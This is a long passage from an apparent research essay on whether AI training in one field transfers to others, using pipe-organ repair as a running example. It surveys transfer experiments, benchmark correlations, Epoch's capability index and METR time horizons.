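Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who now works at Google DeepMind, gave his current forecasts in November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). His median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that in 2027 an AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop. If developers train on only some of those games, this forecast is a good test of whether varied practice produces skill at unfamiliar tasks.

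### Patel's change of mind

Patel now expects broad skill much sooner than he did earlier in 2026, when he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he forecasts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

Progress in mathematics did a lot to change Patel's view. In 2024, models could barely solve problems from high school competitions, and in 2026 one of them solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the subject. Patel argues that AI research suits current models even better, because it rewards persistence, wide knowledge of existing ideas and measurable improvement. Laboratories would therefore need to automate only AI research, and the automated researchers would then find better ways to train models for all other fields.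 In December 2025 he had called it "super implausible" that an AI without a child's basic learning abilities could find such methods.

His description of present models has changed much less. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that they are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. He also says there that GPT-6 does basically everything far better than GPT-3. These claims can all be true, and the last is evidence of some spillover unless laboratories targeted nearly every skill that improved.

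Patel's new argument depends on methods spreading from one field to another. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, for translation, but it also worked for predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and those models are now useful in many other fields. But a method can spread to a new field without making models skilled in it. The methods that work for programming might also work for organ repair, but a developer might still need examples of organ repair to apply them to.

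Patel replies that general improvements in data matter too. He describes a study by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because machine learning researchers had become better at filtering text and generating synthetic text, which didn't require expertise in other fields. Such work should help with obscure subjects as well as popular ones, so it is a plausible source of spillover. But the study measured progress in pretraining, and a model that becomes better at predicting text about organs won't necessarily become better at repairing them.

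### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that success in mathematics will carry over easily to other fields. They see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. Their team had AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. One round of rejections is evidence of a gap but doesn't show that it is growing. The team plans to repeat the exercise regularly with newer models.

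The evaluation organisation METR found a similar contrast in November 2026, summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

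These results count against the simplest form of the investment view. Automating AI research is one of the things laboratories want most, so a lack of money or interest can't explain why models do it badly. A better version of the view is that models gain skills where a laboratory pays for them and can also score the results. Patel and his critics would then disagree mainly about whether progress on the parts of AI research that a computer can score is enough to produce progress on the rest.

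Some of an organ technician's work is easy to score and some is not. A repair either stops the stray note or doesn't, although somebody has to be in the church to hear it. Adjusting hundreds of pipes to suit the building takes judgement, and two good organ builders may disagree about the result. No laboratory is paying for either skill, but if scoring matters as much as these findings suggest, general models should become useful for repairs long before they can be trusted to adjust the pipes.

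## Can training in one field improve skill in another?

Training a model in one field can improve its skill in others, though usually by less than in the trained field, and sometimes it makes the model worse at them. Researchers test this by giving a model extra training in one field and comparing its scores in other fields before and after. They call the effect transfer, or negative transfer if the scores fall. These experiments are better evidence than laboratories' spending because the researchers choose the training data and can measure its effect.

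### How a skill could spread

Training aimed at programming or mathematics could help a model with pipe organs in at least four ways.

The model's pretraining data may include organ manuals and repair threads, but the model may use them badly, for instance by listing every possible cause of a stuck note without working out which one fits. Later training in an unrelated field could improve how it uses this material.

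Fields also share procedures. A programmer can find a fault by switching off half of a program, checking whether the fault remains, and repeating this with the half that contains the fault. An organ technician can do much the same with the parts that connect a key to its pipe. A model that has learned this procedure from software may be able to apply it to organs.

A model can also learn from the prompt. The technician might paste in five pages of the builder's manual and notes on three earlier repairs. GPT-3 could already learn simple tasks from a few examples, and training that rewards careful reading of documents should make a model better at using such material, whatever the subject. This kind of transfer is hard to measure separately, because most transfer experiments test models on questions with no manual attached.

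Finally, some work habits, such as checking results and writing small programs, are useful in almost every field. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, gave seven existing models a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with internet access, and set them problems outside programming. One task asked for three sentences about medieval history that had the same number of characters and no words in common. A model wrote a program to count the characters and compare the words, then searched combinations until it found 363 that qualified. In a chemistry task that gave only the names of compounds, a model installed software to convert the names into molecular structures.

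Access to the sandbox raised DeepSeek-V3.2's mathematics score from 89.8% to 97.7% without further training. The benefit was less reliable in biomedicine, where GPT-5's score fell from 55.8% to 49.0%.

### Computer code in pretraining

Developers have long suspected that code in the pretraining data helps models with tasks unrelated to programming. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this in *To Code, or Not to Code?* by pretraining 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. One model trained on 400 billion tokens of text without code. Another trained on 200 billion tokens of code, then on 200 billion tokens of a mix of 90% text and 10% code. The second model saw less than half as much ordinary text, yet it did 8.8% better on tests of reasoning in ordinary language.

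That is a relative gain, so a score of 50 would have become 54.4. For comparison, making the models six times larger improved the same kind of reasoning by 5% to 9%, depending on the training recipe.

Factual knowledge, however, got worse as the share of code in the training data rose. Aryabumi and colleagues trained six small models on 200 billion tokens each, with different shares of code. With 25% code, reasoning was 3.4% better than with none, and general knowledge was 3.4% worse. With 75% code, reasoning held up, but general knowledge was 31% worse. A model trained only on code did 18% worse at reasoning and 86% worse on general knowledge. Models seem to learn some method from code that is useful in ordinary language, but code contains few of the facts that general knowledge tests cover, and when the amount of training data is fixed, adding code leaves less room for text that contains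 them.

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which pooled results from many existing models, puts the best share of code for reasoning in ordinary language at 15% to 25%. Microsoft AI used almost 55%, but this need not hurt niche knowledge, because its pretraining data also included about 4.5 trillion tokens of general web text, more than 20 times the entire budget of each of those six small models. A developer with that much data can add a great deal of code and still include more facts than a small model could absorb.

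An earlier paper, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), reports on models with 2.8 billion and 4.2 billion parameters that were trained with Python code in place of some of their web text. Scores on ordinary language tasks held steady with up to half the data in Python. Scores rose greatly on bAbI, a set of short puzzles that require keeping track of changes, such as who is holding an object after several people have passed it around. Following a program also requires keeping track of changing values, so the two tasks seem to share a procedure.

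The gain was clear only when the web text came from a collection with code filtered out. It was less clear with a second collection that still contained a little code, which may already have taught those models part of the skill.

*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) proposes a more detailed mechanism for a related skill, operating other programs. To do this, a model usually has to write a tool call, a short message in a strict format full of brackets, quotation marks and labels. These symbols are common in code and rare in prose. In code, brackets almost always close and a label almost always comes before its value. A model that has read a lot of code therefore starts with a strong tendency to write valid tool calls. It would need the same format to query a parts catalogue for organs.

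Evidence of transfer from later stages of training is weaker than it first appears. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares 14 base models without further training and after tuning on code, ordinary language, or an equal mixture of the two. A version tuned on code or on the mixture came first on 64% of the ordinary language tasks. But two of the three tuned versions had code in their tuning data, so one of those two would have come first about 67% of the time if all three had been equally good. On tasks in mathematics and understanding code, the figure was 86%, which is better evidence of transfer, but only to closely related fields.

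### Reinforcement learning in one field

Pretraining covers so many subjects that some transfer between fields is unsurprising. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a harder test of transfer, and it matters more for forecasts, because labs now use it to target particular skills.

In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), Hu, Zhu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each copy practised on 40,000 problems from one field: mathematics, programming, or knowledge-based questions. All three then took 16 tests, including some in medicine, law and finance. None improved significantly overall outside its own field. Training on mathematics raised mathematics scores by 3.1 percentage points and lowered scores in the other two fields by an average of 1.8 points.

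Practice in mathematics helped with programming, but neither mathematics nor programming practice helped with medicine, law or finance. The copy trained on knowledge questions got better at mathematics but worse at knowledge questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming share a structured way of reasoning, with exact steps and definite answers, whereas questions about law or finance require interpretation and have no common template.

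Hu and colleagues also repeated the mathematics training with a different model with 3 billion parameters. It gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points in other fields, and the smaller gain was statistically significant. They still count this as a failure to generalise, because the gap between the two gains was about five points for both models. That is a reasonable way to judge a training method, but a technician who wants help with an organ cares only whether the model improved outside mathematics.

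The study also compared 18 publicly available models with their pre-RL versions. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the fields they had practised and lost 3.2 points elsewhere. This comparison is very noisy. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the fields they had practised. In one family of models, trained on programming problems by the same method at several sizes, the 7-billion-parameter version lost 23 points outside programming, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained 24.

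Changes that large probably reflect more than skill. A model trained on financial questions fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, where each answer is yes, no or maybe. Guessing would score about a third, so even before its extra training the model must usually have failed to answer in a form the scoring program could read. Some of the apparent losses may therefore come from badly formatted answers, which a better prompt could fix.

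### Learning to predict what a computer will do

A larger experiment had much more encouraging results. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes models that predict how a computer system will respond to an action. For example, given a typed command, the model must write what the screen will show next. Another model compares this prediction with the real output and scores it from 0 to 100.

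The Qwen team took a model with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, and used RL on typed commands alone. Its score for predicting the results of typed commands rose from 32.8 to 47.0. It also improved in three kinds of system that the RL had left out:

- software engineering tools, from 52.0 to 63.5
- web search, from 20.2 to 32.0
- connections to outside services, from 53.5 to 58.5.

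The team concludes that the model learned general knowledge about how systems respond to actions and how errors spread. But part of the gain may simply have come from quickly learning what a good prediction looks like, including the right layout and level of detail. The model had no earlier training in this kind of prediction, its scores in all the systems began to rise within the first ten steps of RL, and the training reward used the same five scoring criteria as the test. Practice with typed commands is also unlikely to have taught it what web pages contain.

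A second experiment reduces some of this doubt because it tested whether the model could do real tasks. The team used RL to teach the same starting model to predict single responses in seven kinds of computer system, without using any tools. They then had it carry out long tasks that required tools, with no further training. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the test of typed commands, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. It also improved by 9.0 to 11.3 points on three benchmarks whose kinds of task had not appeared in the prediction training.

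The records of the model's reasoning suggest that it improved by learning to predict the results of its actions more accurately. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before the RL, the model assumed that the server chose a delivery route before checking the recipient, so it kept changing the routing until time ran out. After the RL, it correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient first, and it fixed the list of valid recipients. Across many tasks, the share of its explicit predictions that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. Predicting the result of a step before taking it is also useful in other fields, such as dismantling an organ.

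All these tasks took place on computers, so the experiment shows transfer from one kind of computer work to another. That is valuable because so much office work happens on computers, but the experiment doesn't show transfer to law or medicine.

### Learning to work with files and programs

Cheng and colleagues tested a wider range of fields. They used RL to train models inside the sandbox on questions about ordinary documents, including encyclopedia articles, fiction, news and academic tests. The documents were in files, often among irrelevant ones, so a model had to search for the relevant information. None of the training questions came from the benchmarks the team later used to test the models.

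They also trained copies of their smaller, 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics or software engineering instead. The table gives the model's percentage scores when it could use the sandbox.

| Test field | Before RL | After RL on general documents | After RL on mathematics | After RL on software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.5 | 53.3 | 51.0 | 36.5 |
| Physics | 25.6 | 30.3 | 31.4 | 21.2 |
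| Chemistry | 49.3 | 63.3 | 60.0 | 47.8 |
| Biomedicine | 9.4 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 9.2 |
| Long documents | 10.5 | 17.6 | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Following instructions | 29.0 | 38.7 | 37.0 | 33.0 |
| Software engineering | 11.2 | 12.8 | 15.2 | 17.4 |

Training on general documents improved every field, and it raised mathematics scores in the sandbox slightly more than training on mathematics did. These gains need correcting, though, because before training the small model used the sandbox so poorly that it scored higher in mathematics without it, at 46.0%. Measured from that score, the improvement to 53.3% is about 7 points rather than 21. The corrected gain in chemistry is also about 7 points.

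The small model's habits also changed in a way that fits these results. Before training, it took an average of 24 turns per task in the sandbox and rarely did anything useful. Afterwards it took 7, and a much larger share of them involved reading files or calculating. Without the sandbox, its use of phrases that indicate checking, such as "let's verify", rose from about 20 per answer to 37. Counting phrases is a crude measure, since a model can write "let's verify" without verifying anything, but the small model's mathematics score without the sandbox also rose, from 46.0% to 51.0%.

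A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, gained much less from the same training. Its score on long documents rose from 23.9% to 36.1%, which should help it learn from a manual. In the other six fields, the changes in its sandbox scores ranged from −2.3 to +3.0 points. This model had specialised in programming and already used files and calculations often, so it had fewer bad habits to correct. A model may benefit only once from acquiring a habit, in which case the leading models probably already have much of that benefit.

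### When training in one subject needs help from another

The subject of a training problem may matter less than the kind of thinking it requires. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters to draw uncertain conclusions from limited evidence. An example is estimating the likely strength of an athlete who wins consistently but loses one match. A program calculated the probability of each answer, and the models learned to match those probabilities through imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

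Training models only on sports questions also reduced their errors on healthcare questions, such as estimating something about a patient from a few observations. The same procedure had generated both sets of questions, with the same number of clues and similar types of query, so the models had to apply a familiar form of reasoning to a new subject. That is easier than handling a real patient's records. Adding healthcare and general scenarios to the training reduced the errors further, but healthcare was then a field that the training targeted.

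Zhang and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. Training raised its accuracy only from 60.0% to 61.2%, but reduced its calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, from 0.281 to 0.112. The model's confidence had become a much better guide to which of its answers to trust. For a technician deciding whether to take apart a wind chest, that could be more useful than a few extra correct answers.

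In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (November 2026), Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues trained models to propose new materials, a field that also requires specialised knowledge. The model received a set of chemical elements and some desired properties and had to name the exact material. Its answer counted as a success only if that material had entered a public database after the training data ended.

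The researchers found that models made more discoveries when more of their training examples were one-offs, meaning combinations of elements that appeared only once. They attribute this to one-offs teaching a model how much it has not yet seen, which leads it to give more weight to new possibilities. The same tendency also produces more false proposals.

Another experiment tested whether one-offs from genomics, where the task was to edit a stretch of DNA to change its activity, would help with materials. A 20-billion-parameter model trained on 4,000 materials examples and 4,000 genomics examples generally discovered more materials as the share of one-offs in the genomics data rose. When all the genomics examples were one-offs, it slightly outperformed a model trained on the materials examples alone. Having twice as many examples could explain some of that small lead, but not the general rise,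 because every mixed training set was the same size.

The effect disappeared when this training included no materials examples. Models trained only on genomics discovered far fewer materials, and the share of one-offs made no difference. These models may have learned to be bolder, but they lacked the practice in proposing materials that would have made boldness useful. This fits Zhang, Neubig and Yue's finding that RL helped in a new context only if the model had already had a little exposure to it.

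Specialised training can also damage what a model already knows. *LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models for Chinese law. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of legal text and regularly checked how well it predicted Chinese Wikipedia. When it trained for a long stretch on only the most unfamiliar legal documents, it became worse at predicting Wikipedia and did not recover.

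To limit such losses, Li and colleagues made general material 40% of the roughly 100 billion tokens they used for the full models, and they added general examples at the next stage too. This mix makes the finished models poor evidence about transfer. If one of them reasons better outside law than the model it started from, nobody can tell whether the legal cases or the general data caused the improvement. Nearly every commercial model has the same problem, because developers train on many fields at once.

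### Why the results differ

The table below compares the RL experiments that trained on a single field. Gains are in points out of 100, but the tests differ, so only large differences between gains are meaningful.

| Experiment | Parameters | Field of training | Gain in that field | Gains in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Mathematics | +3.1 | −1.8 on average |
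| Hu and colleagues | 3 billion | Mathematics | +6.5 | +1.4 on average |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | 35 billion | Predicting the results of typed commands | +14.2 | +5.0 to +11.8 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 4 billion | Mathematics, in a sandbox | +18.5 | +0.8 to +10.7 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 4 billion | Software engineering, in a sandbox | +6.2 | −4.4 to +4.0 |

Much of the variation comes from how far apart the fields are. The Qwen team's model predicted a computer's response in every test, and only the type of system changed. Hu and colleagues asked a model that had practised equations to answer questions about legal documents. Similarity in the method and form of the task seems to matter most, since reasoning about athletes helped with reasoning about patients, while training on finance did not help with law. By this measure, finding a fault in a musical organ is closer to repairing a car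 than to writing about organ music, although organs probably appear in the pretraining data mostly in connection with music.

Variety also seems to help. In the sandbox experiments, training on questions about many kinds of document improved scores in every field, whereas training on software engineering alone slightly lowered scores in physics and chemistry. This counts against the hope of Mechanize's founders that practice at copying thousands of programs would produce broadly useful habits. But it is far from decisive, because the small model could solve only 11% of the software tasks at the start, so RL had few successes to reinforce. A model that already programs well might learn more general lessons from the same practice.

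Prolonged practice on a narrow set of problems may widen the gap between a model's gains in the field it trains on and its gains elsewhere. Hu and colleagues checked their mathematics model during training and found that this gap grew until the model had been through all the problems once, then levelled off. They attribute this to overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its practice problems.

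The effect of model size is less clear. The 3-billion-parameter model transferred more than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, but the two also came from different developers. Across families of existing models, Hu and colleagues found that size increased gains in the trained field more than gains elsewhere. The smaller of the two sandbox models improved much more than the larger one. These findings are compatible if a larger model has more stored knowledge to apply a new skill to, which increases its gains, but has already learned more of the easy habits, which reduces them.

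Nobody has published experiments like these on the leading models, which are much larger and have had far more training. Aryabumi and colleagues could not afford to test very large models, but they expected their findings to hold at that scale because the results were consistent from 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters, according to VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs' performance at non-coding tasks*. It is plausible that the direction of the effect would hold, but the results give little basis for estimating the size of *w*, the amount a field gains from general progress, for a model such as GPT-6.

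For a niche field, the most useful distinction is probably between facts and method. Another of the Qwen team's experiments separated the two unusually well by training a model to do research in invented worlds, where a simulated search engine returned pages of made-up facts. The model's score on real web research then rose from 34.0 to 50.3. The improvement must have come from method, because none of the facts were true. It doesn't count as spillover, though, because the team was deliberately training the model to search.

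Most practical work needs both knowledge and reasoning. Suppose a model knows the necessary fact for 80% of the problems in a well-documented trade and reasons correctly half the time. If the two are independent, it solves 40% of the problems. Training in other fields that makes it reason correctly 90% of the time would raise this to 72%. In a trade whose members have written almost nothing down, the model might know the necessary fact only 10% of the time, and the same training would raise its success rate from 5% to 9%. RL on mathematics and programming should therefore help most in fields that people have described thoroughly but that no laboratory has turned into practice tasks.

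## Do scores in different fields rise together?

On almost every set of benchmarks that researchers have examined, models that score higher in one field tend to score higher in the others. Unlike the training experiments, this evidence covers the leading models. But it does not show why the fields improve together, or whether models improve enough in an untargeted field to be useful there.

Epoch AI took 15 benchmarks and compared how each pair ranks the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

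Part of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. One of the data sets runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and the newer model would score higher on almost any test. Rankings vary more from test to test when the models were released within a few months of each other.

### Finding a general factor

Researchers use principal component analysis to look for a general capability factor, a single score that accounts for much of the variation between models. They start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They usually rescale each column to have the same average and spread, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores vary more. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out as much as possible. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures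 as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

If the first component gives every benchmark a similar positive weight, it is close to a plain average, and researchers treat it as general capability. The share of variation that it explains depends on how strongly the tests correlate. For *k* rescaled tests that all have the same correlation *r* with one another,

share explained by the first component = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

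The first principal component would explain 20% of the variance in five unrelated tests, and 90% if every pair of the five had a correlation of 0.875. With twenty unrelated tests, it would explain only 5%, so the same percentage is more impressive in a study with more tests.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied the method to 77 base models and eight benchmarks. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component gave most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third to programming alone.

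Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* later analysed newer models on a wider range of benchmarks, all created since 2023. The first component explained about half the variation in scores. The second was barely distinguishable from noise but easy to interpret. Models that scored high on it were good at long computer-use tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch estimated the missing scores from similar models, which may have made the scores look more orderly than they are.

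The general factor may also have weakened. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of human intelligence tests. When Krakauer split the models by release date and used four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when companies began to sell models specialised in reasoning.

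The second figure is based on only four models, and Krakauer treats the change as provisional. Saturation is another possible cause. Once most models score above 90% on a test, the small remaining differences are partly due to luck, so the test's correlation with other tests falls even if the underlying skills are as closely linked as before.

### A perfect correlation with a small gain

Scores in two fields can be perfectly correlated even if they rise much more in one field than in the other. For example, five successive models could improve much more on a coding test than on a test of diagnosing faults in pipe organs, and their scores on the two tests could still be perfectly correlated.

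| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 |
| Niche score | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 |

The correlation is exactly 1, and the first component explains all the variation. Yet the niche score rises only 4 points for every 15-point rise in the coding score. If that ratio held, a model with a perfect coding score would score 31 on the niche test and still be of little use to an organ technician.

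Rescaling the columns removes this information. After rescaling, the two columns are identical, with Model A 1.41 standard deviations below average on both tests and Model E 1.41 above. A correlation measures how consistently a field follows general progress, but not how much the field gains from it (*w* in the earlier formula).

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines each model's benchmark scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) and allows comparisons between models that have not taken the same tests. The index drew on 41 benchmarks in June 2026, and Epoch has since added more.

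The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and links them with an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that fit the observed scores, without using release dates, developers or computing power. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

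The slopes show that the same general progress can raise scores on two tests by different amounts. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The two have the same estimated difficulty.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
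| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The S-shape also matters for the invented niche test, because low scores may mean only that the test is hard. An S-curve fits all five niche scores to within about a point. If a later model scored 98 on coding, the straight line would predict 31 on the niche test, and the S-curve about 52. The existing scores aren't enough to tell which forecast is right, so a low, slowly rising score in a niche is weak evidence that general progress will never make models useful there.

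A model's score on Epoch's index usually predicts its individual scores closely, which is evidence of a general ability. The index's existence alone doesn't prove that there is one, because Epoch built the index on the assumption that one number can describe a model.

### Do laboratories improve every field at once?

Scores could rise together even if skill in one field never helped in another. Suppose a company buys separate training material for each of 12 fields before every release, and each purchase adds 5 points in its own field and none elsewhere. All 12 scores would rise together, and a single general factor would explain all of their variation in a principal component analysis, even though *w* is zero in every field.

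Epoch AI calls this possibility the "contingent" world. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) still lists the reason for the correlations as an open question.

The choice of benchmarks strengthens this objection. Epoch AI looks for tests that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used". These criteria are sensible for an index, but they favour the fields that laboratories are most likely to target, and laboratories can also target a widely used test directly. None of these tables includes a test of organ repair.

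Ruan and colleagues' data gives good reason to doubt that parallel investment fully explains why scores rise together. Developers often release a family of models in several sizes, trained in much the same way. Within these families, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Developers don't normally buy new material for each subject when they train a larger version of the same model, so separate investments can't easily explain why the larger versions did better across subjects. This is evidence of a deep factor in pretraining, but much weaker evidence of one in RL, because their main analysis left out models with post-training.

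Claude's record suggests that scores in different fields don't always rise together. Epoch also calculates versions of its index from mathematics or software tests alone. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better on software, and worse on mathematics, than their general scores would predict. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, so its investment seems to have raised that skill more than others. But the mathematics gap had shrunk to less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic may have started to train mathematics harder, or its work on programming may have begun to improve mathematics too, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

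These specialised indices can't show whether mathematics and programming improve at the same speed. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method rescales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The indices do show which models are unusually good in a field for their general level.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

If a test is written after a model's training has finished, the model can't have memorised the questions, but the company may still have targeted the skill being tested. For example, if a company has trained a model on thousands of programming problems, a new programming problem still measures a targeted skill. A private test in a field with no market, like the organ builders' fault cases imagined earlier, avoids both problems.

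Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* comes close to testing a field that no company targeted. It asks models for the best move in positions from a game that Epoch doesn't name. A program generates the positions by playing random moves and keeps those with a single best move. Epoch withholds the prompt, the example positions and the models' answers, so a laboratory would find it hard to train for the test. Models have improved at these puzzles, which the strict contingent view does not predict. However, laboratories may have trained them on chess or other games, and the improvement could have come from that training.

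A rising score alone would not answer the question, as the example of the five invented models shows. Testers would also need to compare the gain with gains in targeted fields.

A laboratory could test this more directly by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether they receive special training material for one field, such as accounting. If the version without that material improved on the previous model's accounting scores almost as much as the other version did, most of the gain would be spillover. If it barely improved, much of the general factor would be due to parallel investment.

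### Time horizons in different fields

Percentages on different tests are hard to compare, so METR measures progress in human working time. A model has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this measure to existing benchmarks in several fields. Peters, an independent researcher, applied a similar method to attacks on computer systems and reported that the best models had a horizon of 6 minutes (Peters, 2025). These figures describe models from the first half of 2025 and are far out of date, but the differences between fields are still informative.

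| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer by sight or through web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Attacking computer systems (Peters) | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

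Most of these fields were improving at similar rates from very different levels. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so if both fields double every four months, the lagging field reaches the other's present level in a little under two years. This matches METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind.

Computer use also shows how one missing skill can hold back a whole field. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, found that 75% of failures came from inaccurate mouse clicks. Similarly, a model might know everything it needs to about pipe organs but be unable to tell from a recording which pipe is sounding. Its scores would then stay low until it got better at interpreting audio, and might rise quickly after that.

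Self-driving improved much more slowly than the other fields despite heavy, deliberate investment, so money alone does not determine how fast a field improves. It is also a poor test of spillover, because Tesla built the software specifically for driving.

METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but it studied a narrow range of fields. It notes that people may write benchmarks mainly where they expect rapid progress, and that its tests largely missed the central skills of management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. Only one field in its comparison, computer use, had short horizons, so METR could not tell whether weak fields generally catch up.

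In January 2026, METR (2026) again reported that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. Precise comparisons have since become harder. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but the plausible range ran from under 2 hours to over 20, because the model could already do most of the tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute has had the same problem measuring horizons for cyberattacks. It limits how much text a model may process per task, because without the limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

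### Predicting one skill from another

Another test for a shared ability is whether a model's work in one field predicts its skill in another. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), a paper by researchers at LASR Labs, UK AISI and other institutions, used transcripts, the full records of how models solved their tasks. An AI judge read two models' correct solutions to the same easy task and decided which model was more capable. The researchers used many such verdicts to predict each model's skill on harder tasks, with older models of known skill as a guide.

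Transcripts from coding and cybersecurity, where models work through many steps with tools, predicted skill in mathematics and science about as well as mathematics and science transcripts did. But mathematics and science transcripts did not predict coding and cybersecurity skill as well as transcripts from those two fields. Predictions of coding skill from mathematics transcripts had an average squared error of 2.52. Assuming that every new model was as good as the average older one gave a lower error of 2.14, and predictions from cybersecurity transcripts had an error of about a third of a point.

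The study doesn't show that coding skill spreads to mathematics but not the other way round, because nobody trained a model on one field and tested it on another. A correlation between two skills is also the same in both directions, so the difference probably comes from the transcripts. A long record of a model trying commands, reading errors and changing its plan gives a judge more evidence than a short correct answer. An organ association with a small budget may therefore learn more from watching a model work through a few long repairs than from giving it hundreds of quiz questions.

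The same kind of correlation appears in knowledge that developers have no commercial reason to teach. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calculated a general capability score for a range of models, using the first principal component of their scores on ordinary benchmarks, and compared it with their scores on many safety tests. One was WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. Models with higher capability scores generally answered more of its questions correctly.

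Parallel investment is a less likely explanation here, since no company sells a model on its knowledge of weapons. But much of what WMDP covers is close to ordinary biology, chemistry and computer security, which companies do want their models to know. The result is consistent with spillover from incidental data and related training, but it doesn't show that general progress reaches fields far from any that companies target. WMDP also tests knowledge rather than practical skill. A model that can choose the right answer about growing a virus may still be unable to help a novice whose cultures keep dying.

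## Which skills have appeared in fields no laboratory was aiming at?

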